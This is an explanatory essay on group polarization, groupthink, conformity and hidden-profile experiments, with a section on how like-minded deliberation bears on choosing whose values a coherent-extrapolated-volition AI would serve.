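# Group polarization and groupthink in like-minded communities, and what they imply for whose values an AI should serve

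## What group polarization and groupthink are, and why they bear on an AI's values

Group polarization is the tendency of a group's average view to move, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the poor decisions a cohesive group makes when its members seek agreement instead of critically appraising their options. Both ideas come from the social psychology of the 1960s and 1970s and describe what can go wrong when like-minded people deliberate together. They bear on AI because one long-discussed proposal would have a very powerful AI act on the considered wishes of a group of people, and whoever builds the AI has to choose the group.

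### Group polarization

*The Law of Group Polarization*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), collects experiments in which moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist after a discussion, and French citizens became more critical of the United States and its intentions in giving economic aid. Researchers measure the change by asking members to state their views on a scale before and after the discussion, then comparing the two averages. The average shifts reliably, according to EBSCO's reference article *Group Polarization*. Any one member's view may stay the same or even move the other way.

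*Polarization*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found group polarization, and that it is especially severe in like-minded groups. Members of a like-minded group lean the same way on a question before they discuss it, but they need not agree on anything else.

Group polarization happens within a single group, although the word "polarization" suggests two camps drawing apart. If two groups with opposite leanings meet separately, both may polarize, which would increase the distance between them. Sunstein measures how extreme a view is from the group's own starting point, so a committee that begins cautious and ends very cautious has polarized, even if most outsiders would call its final view sensible.

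He gives two explanations, and both can operate at once. People who lean one way tend to know more arguments for that side, so when they pool what they know, each mostly hears new reasons to go further. People also like to compare well with others in the group. Someone who thinks of herself as fairly bold may take a bolder position to keep her standing when she finds that the others are bolder than she had assumed.

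Discussion does not always polarize a group. Groups drawn equally from two opposed extremes tend to converge toward the middle, and on a factual question a group often moves toward the one member who knows the answer. Sunstein also notes that the groups in James Fishkin's "deliberative opinion polls" do not polarize systematically, which he attributes to the materials the organizers supply on each issue. These polls are a form of structured deliberation, meaning discussion with balanced briefing material, a moderator and rules that give each participant a hearing.

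### Groupthink

Janis, by contrast, wanted to explain why capable advisers with access to good information sometimes back disastrous policies. His best-known case was the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he argued that highly cohesive groups are prone to a strong striving for agreement, which suppresses critical inquiry and leads to faulty procedures and bad outcomes. Cohesion means the strength of members' attachment to the group, whether to each other, its task or its standing. Groupthink removes dissent, meaning disagreement that a member voices to the group. Members may still have doubts in private, and a chairman who hears no objection may mistake their silence for agreement.

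Group polarization is a shift in opinion that can be measured with questionnaires before and after a discussion, while groupthink is a theory about why groups make bad decisions. According to the theory, members of a cohesive group censor themselves under conditions such as isolation from outsiders or a leader who announces his preference early. The group then searches poorly for alternatives and, as a result, decides badly. To confirm a case of groupthink, a historian or experimenter has to establish each of these links. A bad outcome is not enough evidence, because groups also fail through bad luck or bad information.

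Group polarization and groupthink can each occur without the other. Jurors who air every argument they can think of and rebuke nobody for disagreeing may still end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. A cabinet that unanimously and fully backs a plan before it meets cannot polarize, because its position can't become more extreme, but its members may well be keeping doubts to themselves. The evidence for groupthink is also a good deal weaker. In a companion article on groupthink, EBSCO notes the irony that a theory about the dangers of unexamined consensus became so widely accepted without much evidence.

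A group can also fail because its members don't share facts. In a hidden profile, members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Sunstein describes an experiment in which groups of three chose among candidates for a marketing job. Each member had received only part of the information in the résumés, and almost none of the groups chose the candidate who best fitted the job. A group can get such a task wrong even if nobody suppresses an objection, because no single member has seen enough to object.

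### Four outcomes of discussion

After a discussion, a group's average view may be more extreme, its opinions less varied, its members more confident, and its judgment less accurate. None of these changes proves another, though people often assume it does, particularly when they treat extremity, uniformity or certainty as a sign of error. An invented example shows why that inference fails.

Five people estimate what percentage of a town's bridges need repair. Before they talk, their estimates are 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, each with a margin of 20 points either way. The average is 60, so the group leans toward the high end of the scale. The table shows three possible effects of discussion, and how far the group's average would then be from the truth if a later inspection found that 70%, or 50%, of the bridges needed repair.

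| | Estimates | Average | Highest minus lowest | Stated margin | Error if truth is 70 | Error if truth is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 20 | ±20 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone moves up by 10 | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 70 | 20 | ±20 | 0 | 20 |
| Everyone adopts the average | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0 | ±20 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone becomes surer | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 20 | ±10 | 10 | 10 |

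When everyone moves up by 10, the group polarizes. If the truth is 70, the move makes the average exactly right. If the truth is 50, the same move doubles the error, even though people make it for the same reasons and feel just as much that they have learned something. When everyone adopts the average, variety disappears and accuracy doesn't change. When everyone becomes surer, the estimates are no worse than before, but the added confidence is unearned. With the narrower margins, two of the five people now rule out the true figure, whether it is 50 or 70. Sunstein cites work by Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez in which people became more confident after talking to others but didn't make better decisions.

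A view is not wrong just because it is extreme. Sunstein finds features of a social cascade, in which people take up a view because others appear to hold it, in both the antislavery movement and the rise of Nazism. He also does not think that people who polarize are irrational, since it is reasonable to respond to the arguments they hear and to care about their reputations. He worries that people can reach a factual, legal or moral mistake through a series of reasonable steps, with nothing in the process to warn them.

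Accuracy is harder to judge for questions of value, because inspection can't settle them. One workable substitute is to ask whether members would keep their view after learning the relevant facts and hearing the arguments their group lacks. Some people think moral questions have true answers in a stronger sense, but even by this weaker test a group can be confidently mistaken about what it wants.

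The bridge example also contains an error that polarization did not cause. If the truth is 70, nobody in the group began too high. Their mistakes all ran in one direction, and averaging could not remove them. This is correlated error: mistakes that members share because they have common sources, assumptions or influences. The usual argument for trusting groups assumes its absence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015)

 

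opens with the classic case: at a farmers' fair, Francis Galton found that the median of 784 independent guesses at the weight of an ox was better than any single guess. Such errors cancel, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) explains, when the guesses are independent and fall symmetrically around the right answer.

A standard formula shows how much depends on independence. If *n* people guess without any overall bias, each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average's error is

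σ²/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not. If each person's error has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 independent people will typically miss by 1. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the average will typically miss by about 4.6, and adding more people from the same pool can't bring that below about 4.5.

Talking can make a group's judgment worse. People who learn each other's estimates usually shift toward the more common values, so if the group was biased to begin with, its opinions cluster around the biased value. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, the members can then agree on something far from the truth. Talking can also help, but *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) reports that earlier studies conflict,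 with some finding that social influence improves estimates and others that it produces bias and herding.

### Selection and influence

Suppose that the two people with the lowest estimates, 50 and 55, lose patience and leave before anyone has changed an estimate. The remaining estimates are 60, 65 and 70, so the group's average rises from 60 to 65 and the gap between highest and lowest halves. Someone who surveyed the group before and after might conclude that the members had persuaded each other to hold more extreme and more similar views.

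A group's views can shift through selection, as dissenters leave and people who already agree join, or through influence, as members change each other's minds. Laboratory experiments can isolate influence by keeping the same people in the room and recording each person's view twice. In a profession, a political movement or an online forum, membership changes all the time, so a survey of current members cannot separate the two. Nor can it show that either has done any harm, since people may also agree because each of them has looked at good evidence.

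Selection and influence can reinforce each other. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, argues that "exit", the departure of members who reject the group's direction, can strengthen polarization over time. Those members take their arguments with them, so the people who stay hear a more one-sided discussion, which may move them further and prompt the next departure. This can happen even if nobody silences anyone. In an earlier thought experiment, Sunstein imagined a group that meets every month and shifts a little each time, until its members hold positions more extreme than any of them held at the start. He knew of no study that had tested this.

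Better rules of debate can help when a group's members influence each other badly, but they do little when potential critics never joined.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the extrapolation base

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that connects all this to AI. In the essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It should act where those wishes agree, rather than on moral principles its designers wrote into it. His simplest illustration is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. Harder cases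 may have no definite answer. Yudkowsky calls the uncertainty or variability in someone's extrapolated wishes "spread", and where it is large, he wants the AI to leave options open.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses the term "extrapolation base" for the set of people whose values the AI idealizes. Yudkowsky chose all of living humanity because he thinks programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. A few designers could instead use only themselves as the base, reasoning that their idealized selves will decide to include everyone if that is right. If those designers are like-minded and share a mistake, extra knowledge may correct it, as it corrects Fred's. But the mistake may also survive, because the extrapolation starts from their present judgments, including their judgment of what would count as becoming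 wiser, and no one in the base starts from different ones. Their agreement would then look like the coherence that entitles the AI to act, when a wider base might have shown disagreement and held it back. Voters, rivals and successors can undo an ordinary committee's error, but a sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody able to undo the designers' error. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming such a machine with their own values and committing the future to glorious deaths in battle.

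## Experiments on how discussion shifts the views of like-minded groups

Whether a like-minded group would drift as it deliberated depends on whether discussion moves groups away from the average of their members' opinions, which psychologists have tested since 1961. That year, James Stoner, a master's student at MIT's School of Industrial Management, reported in his thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, that his groups did not settle near that average. Research from the 1920s and 1930s had suggested that groups choose more moderately than individuals do, which had made a result near the average seem likely.

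### The risky shift

His participants read short dilemmas and advised the person in each one. In a typical dilemma, an electrical engineer with a wife and child has a job for life on a modest salary. A small new company offers him more money and perhaps a share of the company, but it may fail. Participants marked the lowest chance of the company succeeding at which they would advise him to move: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10. They could also advise him not to move at all. A lower number meant a greater willingness to take risks.

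Management students answered alone and then discussed the dilemmas in groups of six until they agreed on an answer. Twelve of the thirteen groups tended to choose riskier answers than their members had chosen alone. Early studies with the same questionnaire found the shift even when people answered privately after the discussion, and when researchers waited two to six weeks to ask, so members were not simply going along with the group while in it.

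Researchers called this the "risky shift", and some looked for an explanation specific to risk, such as the idea that people feel less responsible for a gamble when others share the decision. But some dilemmas reliably made groups more cautious, which shared responsibility cannot easily explain. In both kinds of dilemma, groups moved further toward the side their members already favored. *Group Influence*, a textbook chapter by one of the original researchers, counts more than 300 studies in this line of research and presents it as an interesting discovery that first led people to the wrong conclusion.

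### From risk to political and racial attitudes

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) gave the effect its present name after finding it in attitudes unrelated to gambling. They asked 140 French schoolboys how far they agreed with statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, on a scale from −3 to +3. The boys answered alone, discussed each statement until they reached a common position, and then answered alone again. On average, they began mildly favorable to de Gaulle (0.90) and mildly unfavorable to Americans (−0.61). Their groups settled on more extreme averages of 1.18 and −1.09, and the shift remained when the boys answered alone again.

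These averages come from *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review that Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude wrote in the early 1970s. The review also covers experiments by Willem Doise, by Colin Fraser, Celia Gouge and Michael Billig, and by Gouge and Fraser. The table gives the size of the shift in each experiment, and the last column gives it as a share of the whole scale.

| Experiment | Scale | Before | After | Shift |
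|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni: de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 4.7% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni: Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8.0% |
| Doise: a group the participants belonged to | −3 to +3 | −0.34 | −0.60 | 4.3% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig: dilemmas where most leaned to risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 12.5% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig: dilemmas where most leaned to caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3.0% |
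| Gouge and Fraser: social issues where most agreed | 1 to 11 | 3.26 | 2.47 | 7.9% |
| Gouge and Fraser: social issues where most disagreed | 1 to 11 | 7.33 | 7.56 | 2.3% |

Every average moved away from the middle of its scale, though not every shift was statistically reliable. Fraser and his colleagues, for example, found a reliable shift only for the risky dilemmas. Most of the shifts were also small. A single discussion between strangers does not turn moderates into extremists, and expecting that of a real community means assuming that the effect builds up over many discussions, which these experiments did not test.

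The French schoolboys leaned one way on average, but nobody had sorted them into like-minded groups. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) measured racial prejudice among American high-school students, grouped those with similar scores, and had each group discuss statements about race relations without requiring agreement. On a scale from −9 to +9, where higher numbers meant less prejudice, the unprejudiced groups rose from 2.94 to 3.41, while the prejudiced groups fell by well over a point, to −3.01. Discussion had therefore widened the gap between two sets of students who never met each other. Students who answered twice without discussing race in between showed no such change, so repeating the questionnaire was not the cause.

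Lamm and colleagues noted that results like these can arise without anyone adopting a more extreme view. For example, four people might start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, an average of +1.5. If only the dissenter moves during discussion, from −2 to 0, the average rises to +2.0 and the group has polarized. But the members' average distance from the neutral point, regardless of direction, has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0.

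When a sample leans one way, random groups of four will often contain three people on one side and one on the other, so Lamm and colleagues attributed much of the published evidence to minorities yielding to majorities. Sorting people into groups by their initial views reduces this problem but may not remove it. Myers and Bishop's prejudiced groups started only a point or two below the midpoint of a 19-point scale, and some of their members may well have started above it.

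If a minority gives way during discussion, the community loses its disagreement, so a community worried about its own reasoning should protect the minority. That remedy doesn't apply when everyone starts on the same side and still becomes more extreme, because there is no minority to protect. Lamm and colleagues accepted that this also happens, citing a study in which individual positions became more extreme. They thought the likely cause was a discussion in which nearly all the arguments favored one side.

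### New arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed that idea into persuasive arguments theory. In this theory, a person's position reflects the balance of the arguments she knows for and against a proposal, and it shifts when discussion adds new ones.

Suppose three colleagues are considering a proposal. All three know the same objection to it, and each also knows two arguments in favor that the others haven't thought of. After they share all their arguments, each knows six in favor and still only one against, so each is much surer of the proposal than before.

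The result depends on who knows what, as two variations on the example show.

| What the three colleagues know | Each one's balance before | Balance after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Two different arguments for each; one shared objection | 2 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| The same two arguments for; one shared objection | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| The same two arguments for; a different objection each | 2 to 1 | 2 to 3 |

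In all three cases everyone leans toward the proposal by the same amount. In the second, discussion teaches nobody anything and the group should stay where it is. In the third, discussion ought to turn the group against the proposal. So a shared lean does not by itself produce polarization on this account. What members have not yet told each other must also run in the direction of the lean. (The arithmetic assumes that all arguments carry equal weight and that people voice all of them, which real groups rarely manage.)

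In an experiment published in 1975, Burnstein and Vinokur separated the effect of arguments from that of merely knowing other people's opinions. Without any discussion, participants learned what other people had chosen. Some then had time to write down reasons bearing on the choice, while others had to write about an unrelated problem. Participants shifted only when they could think about the reasons behind the other people's choices.

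Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, then tested a case where the argument account and its main rival predict opposite results. They ran two experiments with 455 undergraduates, using groups that contained two camps of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. The rival account, in which people mainly want to stand out as good representatives of their own side, predicts that the camps will move further apart. The argument account predicts that the gap will narrow, because each camp hears reasons it had lacked. The gap narrowed greatly, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison.

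This is good evidence that people respond to arguments they had not considered, but weaker evidence that only those arguments change their views. Two camps in one room may also come to see themselves as a single group and look for a position everyone can accept.

### Comparison with others

On the rival account, views shift because people want to compare well with those around them. A student who admires boldness picks 5 in 10 when advising the engineer and assumes that most people would want 7 in 10. When she learns that the others also picked 5, she realizes that she is only average in boldness, so she moves to 3. If the others reason the same way, the whole group becomes bolder.

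The same mechanism produces cautious shifts when people admire caution. It doesn't require anyone to hear a new argument, so experimenters can isolate it by showing people only how others had answered. Myers did this in work published in 1978. People who saw others' answers before giving their own gave modestly more extreme answers than people who had seen none. Those who had already committed to an answer were harder to move.

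A defender of the argument account can reply that someone who learns that her peers are bold will start thinking of reasons to be bold. Burnstein and Vinokur's unrelated writing task was meant to prevent this. The debate continued for some years. In 1977, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments alone adequately explained the shift.

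The two explanations imply different safeguards. If members shift mainly because of the arguments they hear, a like-minded group can protect itself by collecting objections its members don't know, even if no outsiders attend. If they shift mainly because they compare their views with each other's, a list of objections will help much less, because members have a reason to shift regardless of the merits. Letting them answer without seeing their colleagues' views would be more useful.

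### Conformity to what is typical of the group

John Turner, Margaret Wetherell and Michael Hogg (1989) proposed a third account, based on what psychologists call self-categorization. When people think of themselves as members of a group, they form an idea of the typical member and move toward it. That idea need not match the group's average. The most typical position is the one that best combines closeness to fellow members with distance from outsiders. The theory expresses this as a ratio:

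average distance from outsiders / average distance from the other members.

The position with the highest ratio best represents the group.

An invented example shows how this can polarize a group. Five members stand at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 11, so their average is 6. The outsiders they have in mind stand at 1, 2 and 3. The member at 6 is on average 4 points from the outsiders and 1.5 points from the other members, a ratio of about 2.7. The member at 7 is 5 points from the outsiders and 1.75 from the other members, a ratio of about 2.9. The member at 8 is 6 points from the outsiders but 2.5 from the other members, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio is highest at 7, so the group sees 7 as typical of itself. If members conform to that position, their average will rise from 6 toward 7, away from the outsiders.

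If three more outsiders stand at 9, 10 and 11, the ratio for the member at 6 stays at about 2.7, while the ratio for the member at 7 drops to about 2.3. With outsiders on both sides, the member at the group's average is also its most typical, so the group should converge on 6.

Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested predictions of this kind in 1990. Participants gave recommendations on risky, neutral and cautious dilemmas, for themselves and for the group. The researchers expected a group to become more cautious when facing a riskier group, to become riskier when facing a more cautious one, and to converge on its starting average when facing rivals on both sides. The results supported these predictions. Neither of the other accounts obviously explains why it should matter who the absent outsiders are, since those outsiders supply no arguments and are not the people a member wants to impress.

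Conformity here means adopting a view because it seems to be what "we" think, which people can do without feeling pressured. Separate experiments study open pressure, where people give way to a majority they believe is wrong.

### How much each explanation contributes

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis did a lot to settle the dispute over whether persuasive arguments or social comparison causes group polarization. He pooled 33 independent effects from 21 articles published between 1974 and 1982. The weighted average correlation was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for comparison, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He concluded that both processes were real and usually worked together, with arguments having the larger effects.

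These figures come from experiments designed to bring out one process at a time, and the strength of a process in a laboratory depends on how strongly the experimenter applies it. They therefore don't measure how much each process contributes to polarization in ordinary life. According to later summaries of the research, new information tends to matter more when a question has a demonstrable answer, the group cares about getting it right and people respond in private. The wish for approval matters more when the question is one of judgment, the group's goal is harmony and people respond in public. In a group debating what is valuable in front of colleagues, the wish for approval probably matters more than Isenberg's averages suggest.

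Later work has proposed explanations for the shift that don't fit neatly under either heading. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) suspected that people become more extreme partly by repeatedly stating their own view. They varied how often each group member talked about an issue and, separately, how often each heard others talk about it. Repeating one's own view produced a reliable shift, which was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and used them in making their own case. In *Group Polarization Revisited*, Sieber and Ziegler (2019) offer an account based on how much effort members put into processing what they hear.

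Repetition matters because a community that has stopped producing new arguments can still repeat the old ones. According to the argument account, the three colleagues' views should stop shifting once they have pooled all seven arguments. But if Brauer and colleagues are right, those views may keep shifting for as long as the three repeat the arguments.

### Two recent experiments that seem to disagree

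Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, looked for polarization in choices about money and found the opposite. They gave each of 216 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, ten points worth half a euro each. Participants decided how many to keep and how many to give to a local refugee organization. They chose alone, then discussed the choice in an anonymous three-person chat and voted, then chose alone again. Some groups contained people who had first kept similar amounts, while others were mixed. The researchers called people who had first kept more than six points "selfish" and those who had kept fewer "generous". The table shows the average number of points kept.

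| Participants | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, in like-minded groups (48) | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Generous, in like-minded groups (36) | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Selfish, in mixed groups (58) | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
| Generous, in mixed groups (50) | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |

The selfish and generous groups both moved toward an even split, although the change in the generous groups was too small to distinguish from chance. If the groups had polarized, the selfish ones would have voted to keep more than 9.04 and the generous ones less than 2.94. When people chose alone again, they returned to roughly where they had started.

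A Google DeepMind experiment provides contrary evidence. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied Americans online, mainly to learn whether a chatbot that asks people to reflect on their views improves a later discussion. Of the 1,465 people they recruited, 1,173 were in the 391 three-person groups in which everyone completed the study. Participants read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. They then reflected with the chatbot, reflected alone in writing, or watched an irrelevant video, before discussing the policy in their groups by text chat for ten minutes.

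The researchers measured extremity as each person's distance from the neutral point, from 0 to 3. In the 88 groups without members on opposing sides, average extremity rose by 0.32 points during the discussion, from 2.08 to 2.39 (the averages are rounded). In the 303 groups with both supporters and opponents, it rose by 0.04, which could easily be chance. The rise in one-sided groups appeared in all three conditions. Dissenters moving toward the majority could explain the shift in the older experiments, but not here, because these groups had no opposing minority. Some of the rise may still have come from neutral members taking a side.

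Li and colleagues tried to put a supporter and an opponent in every group, but too few recruits opposed two of the policies. As a result, 52.8% of the groups discussing public broadcasting and 16.8% of those discussing facial recognition were one-sided. Because people were not assigned to one-sided groups at random, they may have differed from the rest in ways that also made them more likely to shift their views. After adjusting for topic, starting position and demographics, the researchers still found a difference of 0.23 points, but they ran this analysis after the fact, and adjustment cannot replace random assignment.

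The Karlsruhe experiment also has weaknesses. Jachimowicz and Puppe registered their plan in advance but moved the cutoff between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first choices. The 48 selfish participants in like-minded groups formed only 16 groups, and members of a group usually voted alike, so their votes are not 48 independent observations. These participants also started less than a point below the maximum, which left them little room to become more selfish.

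The difference in stakes doesn't easily explain why the two experiments had different results, although one involved real money and the other only opinions. Participants in the money experiment became selfish again when they chose alone, with money still at stake. An older master's thesis, Runyan's *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, also counts against a simple effect of stakes. Groups chose a gamble for an outside person, and Runyan found no difference in risk between real and hypothetical outsiders. Groups did choose less risk when their decision was binding than when it was advisory, so having to decide may matter more than having something at stake. Runyan also found that groups of friends took more risk than groups of strangers, so the results of the two recent experiments, which both used anonymous chats, may not apply to close communities.

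The task probably matters more. Nearly everyone recognizes an even split as fair, and it lies in the middle of the scale. A selfish person who wants to look decent to two strangers will propose keeping less, even if both strangers privately want to keep more. Jachimowicz and Puppe favor this kind of explanation, and fairness was the most common argument in the chats they studied. The comparison account would predict this when the admired direction runs against the members' own inclination. A dispute over public broadcasting has no such agreed midpoint, and a firm opinion may look better than a lukewarm one.

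The two experiments also measured different things. The moderation in Karlsruhe appeared in a group vote, while the DeepMind researchers asked people for their own opinions afterward. The closest equivalent in Karlsruhe is the final private choice, where like-minded participants ended up neither reliably more extreme nor reliably more moderate than they began. A shift in private opinion in one study and no lasting shift in private choice in the other are much easier to reconcile than polarization and moderation.

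In both experiments, people who met some opposition ended the discussion less extreme than people who met none. Selfish participants voted to keep 7.19 points in like-minded groups and 6.52 in mixed groups, and the Americans became more extreme only where nobody argued the other side.

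## Experiments on silenced dissent, unshared information and false confidence

Opposition can moderate a group only if someone voices it. Members may stay silent about an error they notice, or spend the whole discussion on facts everyone already knows, and they may end up more confident than their evidence justifies. Psychologists have studied these failures mostly with questions that have a right answer, so they can count mistakes as well as changes of mind.

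### Agreeing with a wrong majority

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on certain trials they all named the same wrong line, most of them before the participant answered. People answering alone almost never made mistakes. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of the trials where the group did. A later review of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

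A single ally made participants far more independent. In a 1955 article for Scientific American, Asch reported that participants made only about a quarter as many errors when one of his helpers named the correct line. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when the majority named a line that was somewhat wrong and one helper named a line that was worse. Hearing someone contradict the majority was enough for most participants to report what they saw, even when that person was also wrong.

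Franzen and Mader repeated the basic experiment at the University of Bern, with 202 participants in the final analysis. Each sat with five student assistants, who gave the wrong answer on six of ten trials. Participants who received a flat fee were wrong on 33% of those trials. Adding a Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered that to 25%. Some of the lines were close in length and no control group judged them alone, so a few of the errors may have been honest misjudgments.

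Paying people for accuracy does not always reduce conformity. In a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen, alongside two of the researchers' helpers who gave wrong answers. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* likewise found that people copied each other more in an estimation task when each earned money for their own accuracy than when the group shared the reward.

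These results fit together if people go along with a group for two reasons. Some don't want to stand out, but money gives them a reason to. Others are unsure and treat the group's answer as evidence, and they rely on it more when they care more about being right. So a community that takes a hard question seriously might conform more than one that doesn't.

Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions, again after most of the assistants had answered, all in the same way. They chose at random which answer the assistants would give.

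| Should this group have more power or freedom? | "Yes" when the assistants said yes | "Yes" when the assistants said no |
|---|---|---|
| The Swiss federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points, which is what one would see if 38% of participants repeated whatever the assistants said and the rest gave their own opinion. On trade unions, the effect was large enough to turn a minority into a majority, so a listener could have reached opposite conclusions about what these students wanted, depending on which answer the assistants had given.

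Nobody asked the participants for their views in private, so we can't tell whether they changed their minds or merely kept quiet. Other researchers have tried to separate the two by letting some participants answer privately. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that this comparison can mislead if the participant answers in private while everyone else still speaks aloud. The difference between silence and a changed mind matters because a secret ballot can reveal doubts members are hiding but not doubts they have given up.

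Social influence can change people's opinions more than information does. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) report an experiment in which 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue after discussing it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Only 8% did so after reading information that contradicted their view. The experiment had 58 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

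The participants in Bern were strangers answering mild, general questions that they may rarely have thought about. People may give way less readily on a conviction they have held for years. Friends might find it harder than strangers do to contradict each other, or they might find it safer. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* summarizes an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina that found more conformity when the majority belonged to the participant's own group, as it usually does in a like-minded community.

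### Talking about what everyone already knows

Many of Asch's participants could see that the group was wrong, but in a hidden profile the information is divided so that no member can see this alone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes one in which groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten good or bad points, which other students had rated as about equally important. The table shows how the researchers distributed those points.

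| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good points that all three members know | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Bad points that all three members know | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Good points that only one member knows | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Bad points that only one member knows | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| What each member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| What the group knows in total | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

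C looks like the worst candidate to each member. They have to put their lists together to see that C is clearly the best. If they vote, or settle on the candidate most of them like, they will probably choose one of the other three.

Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985, with groups of four. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers spread the same facts across the members, an arrangement called a hidden profile, 18% chose that candidate. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

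Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, then the chance that at least one of the *n* members who know it will do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each member of a three-person group has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one member knows has a 50% chance of coming up, and a fact that all three know has an 87.5% chance. In a group of ten, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, while a fact that only one member knows still has a 50% chance. In the pilot experiment, groups mentioned 79% of the facts that all members knew and 55% of those that only one knew. They also repeated the shared facts more often.

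Members' preferences make the problem worse. People tend to bring up facts that favor the option they already like, and they judge those facts more credible and important than facts against it. Members who prefer another option therefore resist good points about C even after someone mentions them. Later experiments suggest that judging facts this way would lead almost half of all groups to choose badly even if they shared every relevant fact.

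Lu and colleagues found that groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the facts that only one member held. The number of those facts they covered mattered more than the share of the conversation they spent on them, so a group can repeat itself and still decide well if it eventually covers those facts. Whether groups met in person or by computer made no difference to the quality of their decisions.

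### Surer without being more accurate

People can become overconfident just from seeing each other's answers, without any discussion. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw the average for their group of twelve, and some saw every estimate in the group.

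When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true value tended to fall nearer the edge of the range or outside it, so the range became a worse guide for an adviser relying on it. The students still reported more confidence in their final answers than in their first.

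Simon Farrell replied the same year that individual students had in fact improved. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar result for people who estimated proportions in groups of six. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw others' answers once, and to 9.8 after they saw them again. The two findings are compatible, because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

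average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

In the earlier example of the bridges, the five estimates were 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. If the truth is 70, the members' average squared error is 150, of which 100 comes from the group's average being too low and 50 from the spread of the estimates. When everyone adopts the average of 60, the spread disappears and the members' average squared error falls to 100. The members are more accurate by this measure, but the group's average is still 10 too low.

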